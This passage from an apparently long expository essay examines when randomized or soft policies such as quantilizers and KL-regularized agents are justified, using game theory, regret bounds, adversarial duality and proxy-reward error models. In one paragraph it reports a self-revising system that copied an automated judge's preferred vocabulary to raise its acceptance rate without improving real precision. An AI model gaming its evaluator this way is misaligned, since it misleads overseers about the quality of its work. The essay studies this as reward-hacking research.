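Here p_1 is the algorithm's starting distribution, Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η is a positive number that controls how quickly the algorithm reacts. This is the KL-regularized policy with p_1 as the reference policy, past reward as the proxy reward and η in place of β.

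The usual measure of success is *regret*, which is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight minus the agent's expected total. A short proof gives an upper bound on the algorithm's regret. In round t, Z grows by a factor of

Σ p_t(a) · exp(η r_t(a))

where r_t(a) is the reward of a in that round. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved implies that this factor is at most exp(η g_t + η²/8), where g_t is the algorithm's expected reward in round t. If G is its expected total over T rounds, then log Z_T is at most ηG + η²T/8. But Z_T is a sum that includes a term for the best option, a*, so log Z_T is also at least log p_1(a*) + η R_T(a*). Combining the two bounds gives

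R_T(a*) − G ≤ (1/η) · log(1/p_1(a*)) + η T/8

The first term is the KL penalty for choosing a* every time, and it falls as η rises. The second term accounts for the risk of reacting too strongly to recent rewards. With two options that are equally likely at the start and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.0235. Each term is then about 29.4, so the regret is at most about 59. This holds even if the adversary sees the algorithm's probabilities before it sets the rewards, as long as it does not see the draw.

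No deterministic rule can match this. An adversary who knows the rule can work out which option it will pick next, then give that option a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After 10,000 rounds, the rule's total reward is 0. The two options' rewards add up to 10,000, so the better option's total is at least 5,000, and so is the regret.

The algorithm can also exploit a weak opponent, which a fair coin can't. Suppose Ann plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies against Bob, who plays heads 60% of the time. Always playing heads would earn her 2,000 on average, and flipping a fair coin would earn her nothing on average. With exponential weights, she can expect to earn at least 1,882, because her expected regret is at most about 118. This is twice the bound for payoffs between 0 and 1, since payoffs here range from −1 to 1. Even if Bob plays cleverly, she can expect to lose at most about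 118, or 0.012 per round.

This bound on regret can be used to prove the minimax theorem. Suppose Ann uses exponential weights, and in each round Bob makes his best reply to her current probabilities. Her average payoff can't exceed what she could guarantee by choosing first, because Bob always chooses after seeing her probabilities. But Bob's choices average out to a mixture, and her best single action against that mixture earns at least what she could get if he chose first. Her regret per round shrinks towards zero, so what she can guarantee by choosing first must equal what she can get when Bob chooses first. Krever and colleagues' list of standard methods for solving zero-sum games includes programs that learn this way by playing against themselves.

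The success of exponential weights offers only limited support for a soft policy that acts once on a fixed proxy reward. The algorithm relies on feedback after every round and becomes less soft as evidence accumulates. If one option earns 0.1 more per round than another, the algorithm is only 1.3 times as likely to choose it after 100 rounds, but billions of times as likely after 10,000. The coefficient on average reward per round, which corresponds to β, is ηt, so it grows with every round. A KL-regularized policy with a fixed β and a fixed proxy reward stays equally soft however often it acts.

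### What to believe about an opponent

If neither player can see the other's policy, the case for randomizing is weaker. Matching pennies has one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and in it both players toss fair coins. But if Bob is tossing a fair coin, he isn't trying to take advantage of Ann, so she doesn't need a coin to prevent it. She expects 0 whether she plays heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so she may toss a coin but has no positive reason to.

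Icard discusses a more forceful objection that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey published in 1982. They advise players to form a view of what the opponent will do and choose the best reply, as they would with any other uncertain event. If Ann thinks Bob plays heads 55% of the time, she should play heads and expect to win 0.1, because flipping a fair coin would make no use of that belief. Expected utility theory gives no special weight to the worst case, so her minimax strategy is not rational merely because it is safe.

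But Bob may be better than Ann at this. *The Power of Noise* imagines someone who starts losing at rock-paper-scissors, and notes that randomizing would stop the losses. The opponent only has to be a better player, not a superintelligence. Zollman reports that the professional poker player Annie Duke had this problem against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed it. She switched to a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and beat him.

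An opponent can also learn before the game begins. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, studies chess players who memorize good replies in advance. Chess always has a best move, so in principle a player never needs to randomize. But real players don't have time to find that move, and one who always plays the same openings is easy to prepare for. Orton proves that if a player's games tend to reach the same few positions, a small set of memorized moves is enough to exploit them. The number of moves his method needs grows exponentially with the entropy of the positions reached. He also shows that a player who does well in equilibrium against opponents who prepare must be fairly unpredictable. In this model entropy is valuable because it makes the opponent's preparation harder, whereas the KL-regularized agent gets an entropy bonus whether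 or not it has an opponent.

*The Power of Noise* is partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. He accepts randomizing against a hostile superintelligence, but argues that planning for the worst case makes little sense in a non-adversarial environment. The essay responds that worst-case guarantees are useful even without an opponent. Software engineers want a component that works on any input, because they don't know where others will use it and can't check from a single input whether inputs follow an assumed distribution.

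The two sides disagree less about an opponent who knows the policy. If Ann believes that Bob will learn her probabilities and reply to them, her beliefs about his choice depend on her own policy, and she maximizes expected utility by tossing the coin. The two sides still disagree about when she should assume such an opponent. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that Bob knows her policy, and otherwise expects him to play heads 55% of the time, always playing heads is worth 0.95 · 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.045, which is better than the coin's 0. If she thinks the chance is 10%, always playing heads is worth −0.01, so she should toss the coin.

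### Unpredictable without a coin

An opponent who can't predict an action can't exploit it, whether or not the action is random. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed this for poker in 1949, and Zollman describes a simplified version of their game. The responder has a card with a number y between 0 and 1, which both players can see. The bettor's hidden card x is equally likely to be any number in that range. Each player puts in $1. The bettor may then bet another $2, which the responder must match or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

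Suppose y is 0.6, so the bettor has the better card 40% of the time. The bettor should always bet with the better card. If the bettor never bluffs, the responder folds to every bet, and the bettor loses an average of 20 cents per game. If the bettor always bluffs with a losing card, the responder matches every bet, and the bettor loses an average of 60 cents. The best strategy is to bluff with a third of the losing cards. One bet in three is then a bluff, the responder does equally well by matching or folding, and the bettor wins an average of 20 cents.

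The bettor could roll a die to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever x is below 0.2 and checking when x is between 0.2 and 0.6 works just as well. This is a pure strategy, and the responder may know it in full. The responder still can't see x, and that provides all the unpredictability the bettor needs.

John Harsanyi extended this idea to most games with mixed equilibria, a result called *purification*. Suppose that each player in matching pennies gets a tiny private bonus for playing heads, which varies from day to day and is as likely to be negative as positive. Ann plays heads when her bonus is positive and tails when it is negative, and Bob does the same. Each now has a definite reason for every choice and is no longer indifferent. But since they can't see each other's bonuses, from each player's view the other is equally likely to play heads or tails.

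The bonuses need not be evenly balanced. If they range from −0.1 to 0.2, Ann plays heads 51% of the time and Bob 49%, and both figures approach 50% as the bonuses shrink. Purification thus explains how mixed strategies can describe the behaviour of people who never randomize.

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger extended this interpretation in 1995. In their view, each player chooses a definite action, and a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about that action. Zollman concludes that game theory gives players a reason to keep others uncertain about what they will do, but no reason to be uncertain themselves if they can keep others uncertain in another way.

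Whether a designer should use a random draw or a hidden input depends on what the adversary might discover. In poker, for example, a policy of bluffing on low cards fails against an opponent who can see the cards. A fresh random draw remains unpredictable even to an adversary who knows the program and everything it has observed.

### Keeping the draw hidden

Tossing a coin protects the agent only if the opponent can't see or predict how it lands. In *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a traveller has to choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Death is waiting in whichever city an oracle has predicted the traveller will choose. If the oracle is always right, deciding on either city is fatal. If it can foresee that the traveller will toss a coin but not how the coin will land, tossing gives an even chance of survival. But if the oracle can also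 foresee where the traveller will go after the toss, tossing doesn't help.

Ordinary opponents can learn the draw too. A poker player who randomizes perfectly but looks nervous when bluffing is as easy to read as one who follows a fixed rule. If Bob sees Ann's coin with probability s before he plays, her expected payoff in matching pennies falls from 0 to −s. In the commitment game, if the follower sees the leader's draw with probability s and otherwise goes Right, an even mixture gives the leader an expected payoff of 3.5 − s, so it is better than committing to Down only if the follower sees the draw less than half the time.

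Software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting value, or *seed*, so an adversary who knows the seed and the program can predict every draw. An adversary who moves after the agent has acted can observe the action without having to predict it. If the adversary chooses the errors in a proxy reward, for example, randomizing helps only if the adversary has to choose them before learning what the agent has drawn.

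## Soft policies as optimal play against an imagined adversary

Unlike a poker player or a port authority, an agent that acts once on a fixed proxy reward r may have no opponent, but r can still differ from what its designers want. Defenders of soft policies treat that difference as if an adversary had chosen it. This imagined adversary knows the agent's policy but not which action will be drawn, and it places the errors in r where they do the most harm. An adversary without limits could defeat any policy, as *When to use quantilization* points out, so the argument depends on how the adversary is limited. The minimax strategy is a quantilizer under one set of limits and the KL-regularized policy under another.

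### The quantilizer's adversary

Suppose the true value of action a is r(a) − c(a), where c(a) is a cost that r leaves out. The adversary may choose any costs that are zero or positive, as long as their average under the reference policy is at most k:

Σ π0(a) · c(a) ≤ k

*When to use quantilization* explains such a limit with the example of a teacher who writes the reward function. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember to penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. Large hidden costs are therefore possible only for actions that are rare under π0.

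Raising the cost of action a by 1 uses up π0(a) of the adversary's budget and costs the agent p(a) on average. Each unit of budget spent on a therefore costs the agent p(a)/π0(a), and the adversary does best by spending everything on the action with the highest ratio. The value that policy p guarantees is

G(p) = E_p[r] − k · max p(a)/π0(a)

In the three-action example with k = 0.5, an agent that always takes A does so at 10 times its reference probability, so the adversary can impose a cost of 5 and leave it with −2. Always taking B guarantees 0.75, and always taking C guarantees −1. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes A and B at twice their reference probabilities. The adversary can impose an expected cost of at most 1 by attacking either action, so the quantilizer guarantees 1.2.

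No policy can guarantee more than the quantilizer's 1.2. Suppose the adversary puts a cost of 1.8 on A, 0.8 on B and nothing on C. These costs average 0.1 · 1.8 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.5 under π0, so they are within the budget. A and B are then worth 1.2 each and C is worth 0, so no policy gets more than 1.2. The quantilizer is therefore a minimax strategy.

Jessica Taylor's optimality theorem covers the general case. A quantilizer's caps are no stricter than its bound on harm requires, because if any action exceeded its cap, harm would exceed the bound under a cost function that penalized only that action. Since a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward that the caps allow, it guarantees at least as much as any other policy with the same highest ratio. Therefore, a quantilizer for some q always achieves the best guarantee.

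The budget k determines which q is best. In the example, always taking A is best if k is below 0.1, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 is best if k is between 0.1 and 1.1. If k is above 1.1, following π0 has the best guarantee of any policy over these three actions, but that guarantee is negative, so an agent that could get a reward of 0 by doing nothing should do that instead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. A rough estimate is enough here because the quantilizer with q = 0.5 is best over an elevenfold range of budgets, but with thousands of actions the ranges would be much narrower.

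If the adversary saw the drawn action before choosing its costs, it could spend its whole budget on that action. The quantilizer's guarantee would then fall to 0.2, below the 0.75 that always taking B guarantees.

Repeated decisions can also strengthen the adversary. Suppose the agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.5. Every pair of actions it might take is then four times as likely as under π0, so an adversary that can attach a cost to a particular pair can raise the agent's expected cost to four times the reference policy's. After 100 decisions, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰. If the costs of separate decisions add up, the factor stays at 2. A cautious designer who can't rule out costly combinations should have the agent quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 2 in either case.

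### The KL-regularized policy's adversary

The adversary in Ortega and Lee's game may subtract any amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, or add to it by choosing a negative Δ(a). Instead of a fixed budget, it faces a penalty that grows exponentially with what it subtracts. The agent's payoff is

Σ p(a) · [r(a) − Δ(a)] + Σ π0(a) · exp(β Δ(a))

where the second sum is the adversary's penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ(a) to zero gives the adversary's best reply to p:

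Δ(a) = (1/β) · log( p(a) / (β π0(a)) )

The adversary subtracts more from an action the further the agent raises its probability above π0(a). Substituting this reply into the payoff gives

E_p[r] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π0) + (1 + log β)/β

The last term is the same for every policy, and the rest is V(p), the objective that the KL-regularized policy maximizes. Maximizing V is therefore the same as playing this game optimally.

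The result is an example of *convex duality*, which describes a curve by its tangents. A concave curve lies on or below all its tangent lines, so its height at any point is the height of the lowest tangent there. The same is true of a concave surface and its tangent planes, and V is a concave surface over the set of distributions. Each of its tangent planes is linear in the probabilities, which makes it an ordinary expected utility. At each distribution, V is the lowest of infinitely many planes, one for each choice the adversary could make, just as Ann's guaranteed payoff in matching pennies was the lower of two straight lines.

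Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the penalty with a firm limit and extend the analysis to sequences of decisions. For a single decision, the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π0(a) · exp(β Δ(a)) ≤ 1

A short argument shows how much such an adversary can take. For any policy p and any permitted Δ,

β · E_p[Δ] − KL(p ‖ π0) = Σ p(a) · log( π0(a) · exp(β Δ(a)) / p(a) ) ≤ log Σ π0(a) · exp(β Δ(a)) ≤ 0

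The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The agent's expected loss is therefore at most KL(p ‖ π0)/β. The adversary can cause exactly this loss by choosing Δ(a) = (1/β) · log(p(a)/π0(a)), which makes the sum in the adversary's limit equal to 1. So p guarantees its expected proxy reward minus this maximum loss, which is V(p).

With β = 1, the adversary's best reply to the KL-regularized policy is as follows.

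| Action | Policy's probability | Ratio to π0 | Proxy reward | Adversary subtracts | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.368 | 3.68 | 3 | 1.302 | 1.698 |
| B | 0.541 | 1.35 | 2 | 0.302 | 1.698 |
| C | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0 | −1.698 | 1.698 |

All three actions end up with the same value, and Ortega and Lee prove that this always happens at the optimum. If one action were worth more than the others after the adversary's choice, the agent could gain by taking it more often. A player who mixes actions in a Nash equilibrium is indifferent between them in the same way.

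### Why the adversary improves the worst action

The adversary adds 1.698 to C's reward because it can't lower one reward without raising another. If it changes nothing, the sum of π0(a) · exp(β Δ(a)) is already at its limit of 1. Raising C's reward shrinks C's share of the sum from 0.5 to 0.092, which lets the adversary lower the rewards of A and B. The agent rarely takes C, so the increase adds only 0.155 to its expected reward, while the reductions to A and B subtract 0.642. The net loss, 0.486, is the policy's KL divergence from π0.

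This also explains why the policy gives C a 9% chance even though A has a higher reward. If the agent never took C, the adversary could raise C's reward without limit and without helping the agent, and could then use C's whole share of the sum to lower the rewards of A and B. An agent that sometimes takes C benefits when the adversary raises C's reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

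The limit also rules out errors that lower the average value of the reference policy π0, so the adversary can't hurt an agent that follows π0. Anyone who adopts the limit as stated is therefore assuming that r does not overrate π0 on average.

If the adversary has a larger budget, the designers no longer have to imagine that r underrates C. Suppose the sum may reach 5.46 instead of 1. The adversary can then subtract 3 from A, 2 from B and nothing from C, which leaves every action worth 0. The KL-regularized policy is still optimal, because the larger budget raises every policy's worst loss by the same amount, log 5.46 ≈ 1.698. However, the guaranteed value falls from 1.698 to 0.

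One cannot tell from a policy alone which adversary it protects against. If the reference policy is uniform, an agent that maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus behaves exactly like one that pays a KL penalty, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the adversary in the entropy version never lowers a reward. Earlier work using this version had concluded that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues prefer the KL version, in which the adversary lowers the rewards of actions the agent favours. They compare their limit with one by Derman and colleagues that leads to the same objective but permits fewer errors.

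### Which errors each policy is built for

The two adversaries differ most in how much they can subtract from rare actions. With k = 0.5, the quantilizer's adversary can subtract up to 0.5/π0(a) from a single action, while the KL adversary, with β = 1 and the original limit, can subtract at most log(1/π0(a)). These maximums are 5 and 2.3 for A, and 500,000 and 13.8 for an action with a reference probability of one in a million.

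The KL-regularized policy is therefore suited to errors that grow slowly as actions become rarer, while the quantilizer is suited to errors that may be enormous on rare actions. This is why the KL-regularized policy can take A nearly twice as often as the quantilizer. The next table shows what each policy guarantees against each adversary.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Guarantee against the quantilizer's adversary (k = 0.5) | Guarantee against the KL adversary (β = 1) |
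|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | −2 | 0.697 |
| Always B | 2 | 0.75 | 1.084 |
| Always C | 0 | −1 | −0.693 |
| Reference policy | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.5) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.507 |
| KL-regularized policy | 2.185 | 0.347 | 1.698 |

The quantilizer does fairly well against the wrong adversary, but the KL-regularized policy does not. Against the quantilizer's adversary, the KL-regularized policy guarantees less than the reference policy and less than half as much as always taking B. Randomizing therefore does not protect against an error if the probabilities were chosen for a different kind of error.

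Neither adversary could cause the 50 units of unmeasured harm that A caused in an earlier example. That harm's average under π0 is ten times the quantilizer's assumed budget. The quantilizer still keeps the expected harm to 10, but the corresponding bound for the KL-regularized policy is about 48, which is almost no protection.

Randomizing helps against both adversaries because each has a single limit across all actions, so the more it lowers one action's reward, the less it can lower the others. If each action had its own limit, the agent would have no reason to randomize, because it could subtract the worst possible error from each reward and take the action with the highest result.

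*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an adversary of this second kind for language models trained on human feedback. The developers have a probability distribution for the reward of each response. The adversary can distort each distribution, but incurs a penalty of b for each unit of KL divergence from the original. If a reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its worst-case value is μ − σ²/(2b). With b = 1, a response with mean 3 and variance 4 has a worst-case value of 1, and a response with mean 2 and variance 1 has a worst-case value of 1.5. The agent should always give the second response, so this adversary makes it cautious but not random. The paper keeps a separate KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. It notes that the two coefficients have different roles, but sets them equal for simplicity.

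### Every concave score is a worst case

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows that these two games belong to a much larger family. An *infrafunction* represents a goal as a set of utility functions and scores a distribution over actions by the lowest expected utility that any of them assigns to it. Any such score is concave, because expected utility is linear in the distribution and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The post's main theorem is the converse, that every suitably continuous concave score is the worst-case expected utility over some set of utility functions.

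The exact statement assumes that the space of options is compact, as any finite set is. Each concave, upper semicontinuous score then corresponds to exactly one closed, convex, upper-complete set of continuous utility functions. *Upper semicontinuous* means that the score may jump up at a limit point but not down. *Upper-complete* means that a set containing a function also contains every continuous function at least as high everywhere. Including those functions never changes the worst case, so the condition only selects one of the many sets that produce the same score.

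The post leaves open what kind of uncertainty about a utility function would make an agent *softmax* over it, that is, take each action with probability proportional to exp(β r(a)). Softmax is the KL-regularized policy with a uniform reference policy, so by the duality result, the agent behaves as if the true utility function could be any u for which exp(β(r(a) − u(a))), averaged over all actions, is at most 1. This answer is not unique, because related work on learning with an entropy bonus, cited by a commenter on the post, leads to a different set of utility functions with the same optimal policy.

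The theorem also sheds light on the town council that multiplied a plan's expected score for jobs, J, by its expected score for housing, H. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its square root, the geometric mean, which is concave. The post proves that geometric means of utility functions are infrafunctions but leaves open which utility functions are in the set. With two scores, the answer is simple:

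√(J · H) = the minimum over w > 0 of (w · J + H/w) / 2

The council behaves as if an adversary set the exchange rate w between jobs and housing after seeing the council's lottery. For plan P, which scores 4 for jobs and 1 for housing, the adversary picks w = 1/2 and the result is 2. For a fair coin toss between P and Q, the adversary's best choice is w = 1, and the result is 2.5.

One commenter on the post interprets a concave score as a capacity for compromise between people with different goals, while the author interprets it as a guarantee against the worst case. The mathematics is consistent with both interpretations, so the council may not be thinking of an adversary.

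The theorem is so general that it does little to support any particular policy. Anyone whose preferences have a concave score could cite it and claim to be guarding against an adversary, even if their taste for mixtures were arbitrary. A defender of a soft policy has to argue that the utility functions in its set describe errors that r might plausibly have.

### From quantilizing to maximizing

A further theorem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* connects quantilizers to maximizers by changing how one measures the size of an error. Suppose the true utility function u may be any function that satisfies

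( Σ π0(a) · |r(a) − u(a)|^s )^(1/s) ≤ ε

This quantity is the L^s norm of the error, more often called the L^p norm. With s = 1 it is the average size of the error under π0. Higher values of s give more weight to large errors, and in the limit only the largest error counts. The best policy has the form

p(a) ∝ π0(a) · max(r(a) − t, 0)^(s − 1)

where t is a threshold that depends on ε. The adversary's best reply is to lower every action above the threshold to exactly t, so t is also the value that the agent can guarantee. In the example, that threshold was 1.2 for the quantilizer. The next table keeps t at 1.2 and changes s.

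| s | Permitted error ε | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Infinite | 1.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When s is 1, the exponent is zero, so the policy scales up the reference probability of every action above the threshold by the same factor, as a quantilizer does. When s is 2, the factor is proportional to how far the action's reward exceeds the threshold. At the other extreme, where no single error can be larger than ε, the adversary can lower every action's reward by the same amount. This leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the agent should maximize reward.

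The case for softness therefore depends less on how large the errors are than on whether they can be concentrated on a few rare actions. A designer who is confident that r is never off by more than 1.8 has no reason to randomize, but if the designer knows only that r is off by 0.5 on average under π0, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee.

### When a random decision reduces risk

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) reached a similar conclusion in operations research, without starting from AI. *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* asks when a decision-maker with no opponent and unlimited time to think can reduce risk by randomizing. The independence axiom implies that randomizing never helps if the decision-maker knows the probabilities and maximizes expected utility. The same is true for many other common measures of risk, though not for a few.

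Randomizing can improve the worst expected result when the probabilities are unknown. In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, an urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if it has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. The urn might contain only the colour the player names, so the worst expected result is a loss of $1. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the chance of losing is one half whatever the urn contains, so the worst expected result is 0.

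Delage and colleagues study decision-makers who judge each option by the worst distribution they consider possible. They prove that for almost any measure of risk such a person might use, there is some decision in which randomizing is strictly better than every definite choice. Their proof uses an urn with balls of many colours. A player who names one colour may be certain to lose, but one who picks among K colours at random loses with probability only 1/K.

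Their example of a manager choosing among five projects closely resembles the quantilizer's game. Each project has a good and a bad outcome, which are equally likely according to the manager's best estimate. An adversary can shift these probabilities, more easily for more profitable projects, but has a single budget for all five. It can turn any of the three most profitable projects into a certain loss if the manager is sure to choose it. Choosing a single project for certain guarantees an expected value of at most $0.50 million. Choosing randomly among the three most profitable projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, guarantees $1.48 million, because the adversary can't sabotage all three at once.

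Randomizing can create a temptation to abandon the result of the draw. In the three-action example, a quantilizer that draws A and then recalculates its guarantee from scratch will find that keeping A guarantees −2, while switching to B guarantees 0.75. Delage and colleagues describe the same temptation for their manager, who could resist it by asking someone else to carry out the draw or by announcing the policy in advance. They accept that some people will reject any standard that creates this temptation, but point out that many organizations already use such standards and may be giving up performance by never randomizing.

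### A Bayesian needs no coin

The usual objection to all these results comes from *Bayesians*, who assign probabilities to whatever they are unsure of and maximize expected utility. Suppose a Bayesian agent is certain that the hidden costs are the worst ones, 1.8 on A and 0.8 on B. Both actions are worth 1.2, so the agent may quantilize, but always taking A or always taking B is just as good.

Uncertainty about where the costs are doesn't give the agent a reason to randomize. Suppose it thinks there is a 36% chance that A alone has a hidden cost, of 5, and a 64% chance that B alone has one, of 1.25. The expected costs are again 1.8 and 0.8, so the agent is still indifferent between A and B. Statisticians call this a *least favourable* belief, because no other belief within the limits gives the agent a lower best expected payoff. By the minimax theorem, that payoff equals what the quantilizer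 guarantees, so a Bayesian with this belief can match it in expectation without randomizing. A small change in the belief makes one option strictly better. If the probabilities are 30% and 70%, A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1.125, and the agent should always take A.

The same objection applies more starkly to the KL-regularized policy. An agent that is certain of the adversary's choice values all three actions at 1.698, so it would be indifferent between following the policy and taking C every time. The probabilities of 0.368, 0.541 and 0.092 are useful only because any others would let the adversary take more. If the agent's belief about the errors stays the same whatever its policy, that belief gives it no reason to choose one set of probabilities over another.

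A defender can therefore justify the random draw only by judging policies by their worst case or by pointing to an adversary that really responds to the policy. Judging by the worst case means giving up expected utility as the standard for choosing policies. A responsive adversary is compatible with expected utility, as when Bob knew Ann's probabilities.

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, defends assuming an adversary of limited power, because this gives a guarantee that holds for every error within the limits. A Bayesian designer could instead give the agent a probability distribution over possible utility functions and let it maximize the average. But the designer would then have to get that distribution right, and an agent that optimized hard for a slightly wrong average might do as much damage as one given a single wrong utility function.

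A commenter on the essay doubted that this gains anything, because describing the right class of adversaries may be no easier than describing the right class of utility functions. The quantilizer partly avoids this problem, because its designer needs a reference policy and a rough idea of k, whereas a Bayesian needs to know how likely each action is to be bad. Misjudging k also does limited damage, since the quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees 2.2 − 2k whatever the true k is. The KL-regularized policy avoids the problem less well, because its limit involves the average of an exponential, which a single large error on a rare action can dominate.

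The essay also claims that Bayesians use adversaries themselves, since money-pump arguments involve an imagined person who exploits the agent. Another commenter replied that such arguments don't rely on a worst case, because an agent with cyclic preferences wastes something whenever it acts on them, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it. A hidden cost on A is different, because an agent that always takes A loses nothing if the cost isn't there.

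A compromise is to use probabilities but give extra weight to bad possibilities. One commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* suggested attending to the worst 10% of the possible utility functions instead of the single worst one. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely. The first values action X at 4 and Y at 0, and the second reverses these values. Every policy has the same average value, 2. An agent that judges each policy only by the half of the utility functions that is worse for it values X and Y at 0 each, but values a fair coin toss between them at 2. This agent has a reason to randomize without planning for the worst conceivable case, but it still violates expected utility theory, so the compromise would not satisfy a strict Bayesian.

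A Bayesian could nevertheless choose to quantilize if a real adversary were likely enough. Suppose that, with probability h, something will respond to the agent's policy by placing hidden costs as harmfully as a budget of 0.5 allows, and that otherwise r is exactly right. Always taking A then has expected utility 3 − 5h, and the quantilizer has 2.2 − h. If h is below 20%, the agent should always take A. Above 20%, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy, so the agent can prefer it without a worst-case rule.

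## Do reward errors behave like an adversary?

A real adversary picks the errors in the proxy reward after learning the agent's policy, but most errors are not a response to the policy. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers does so whichever policy the language model follows. When the error is fixed, some definite action is always best, so treating the error as an adversary's choice is at most a useful approximation.

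Some fixed errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. The proxy still ranks outputs perfectly, so an agent can optimize it as hard as possible without harm.

Other fixed errors do damage because optimization selects overrated actions as reliably as an adversary would. Wahi describes a system that repeatedly revised its own instructions. One revision copied the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

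Finally, the agent may face a strategic party, such as a rival or an attacker, that adapts to the agent's behaviour. Game theory applies literally to this case. For fixed errors, one has to check how well the worst case predicts the outcome.

### One task, two proxies

Wahi compares two proxies in a model small enough to calculate exactly, in which a KL-regularized policy chooses among five outputs. One, called the rare-error proxy here, greatly overrates outputs d and e, which the reference policy seldom produces. The other, the common-error proxy, greatly overrates output a, which the reference policy produces half the time.

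| Output | Reference policy | True reward | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The next table shows the policy's expected true reward as β rises.

| β | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
|---|---|---|
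| 0 (reference policy) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

With the rare-error proxy, soft optimization more than doubles the true reward as β rises, then loses three quarters of that gain by β = 20, where Wahi's calculation stops. Above about β = 25, the policy does worse than π0. With the common-error proxy, soft optimization only lowers the true reward.

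For small β, the true reward changes by about β times the covariance of the proxy and the true reward under π0. The covariance is positive if outputs that score above average also tend to be better than average. It is 0.103 for the rare-error proxy, so gentle optimization raises the true reward, and −0.028 for the common-error proxy, so gentle optimization lowers it. As β grows, this approximation fails, and the result depends on the true reward of the top-scoring outputs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly concludes that training on human feedback raises quality when the learned reward is aligned with true quality and can amplify the learned reward's errors when it is not.

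Planning against the quantilizer's imagined adversary leads to a good choice in both cases, if the designer knows the adversary's budget. The rare-error proxy overrates outputs by 0.023 on average under π0. A designer who knew this and wanted the best guarantee would choose q = 0.2. That quantilizer's true reward is 0.79, the highest of any quantilizer with this proxy and higher than the KL-regularized policy reaches at any β. The common-error proxy overrates them by 0.45 on average, and the best guarantee comes from following π0, which is again the right choice. But a designer who assumed an average of 0.023 for this proxy would choose q = 0.5 and produce a every time, for a true reward of 0.

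The KL adversary is a worse guide here. Its original limit covers the rare-error proxy's errors only up to β = 0.88, where the true reward is 0.40, so a designer who insisted on that guarantee would give up most of the possible gain.

### Which errors the quantilizer can handle

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that r may overrate actions but never underrates them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the adversary can also make some actions better than they look, while the reference policy's average hidden loss is still at most k. The next table applies the paper's results to the three-action example with k = 0.5.

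| Errors allowed | Always A | Quantilizer (q = 0.5) | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r never underrates an action | −2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| r overrates no action by more than 1, but may underrate without limit | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| r overrates no action by more than 5, but may underrate without limit | −2 | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| No limit on either | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.6 |

In the third row, the adversary makes C better than it looks by 4. The quantilizer gains nothing from this because it never takes C, but the change raises π0's average, which lets the adversary lower A and B by 5 each.

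Carey proves that a quantilizer never has the best guarantee when r can underrate actions without limit. If overrating has a limit, the best choice is either to maximize r or to follow π0. This is because any policy can be split into a share that copies π0 and a remainder. The copied share guarantees what π0 guarantees, and the remainder guarantees at most the highest proxy reward minus the most that r can overrate an action. The policy's guarantee is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed the larger one. If r can also overrate actions without limit, only π0 has any guarantee.

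The argument for the quantilizer still holds if r underrates actions slightly. In the example, the quantilizer still beats π0 as long as r underrates no action by more than 0.6.

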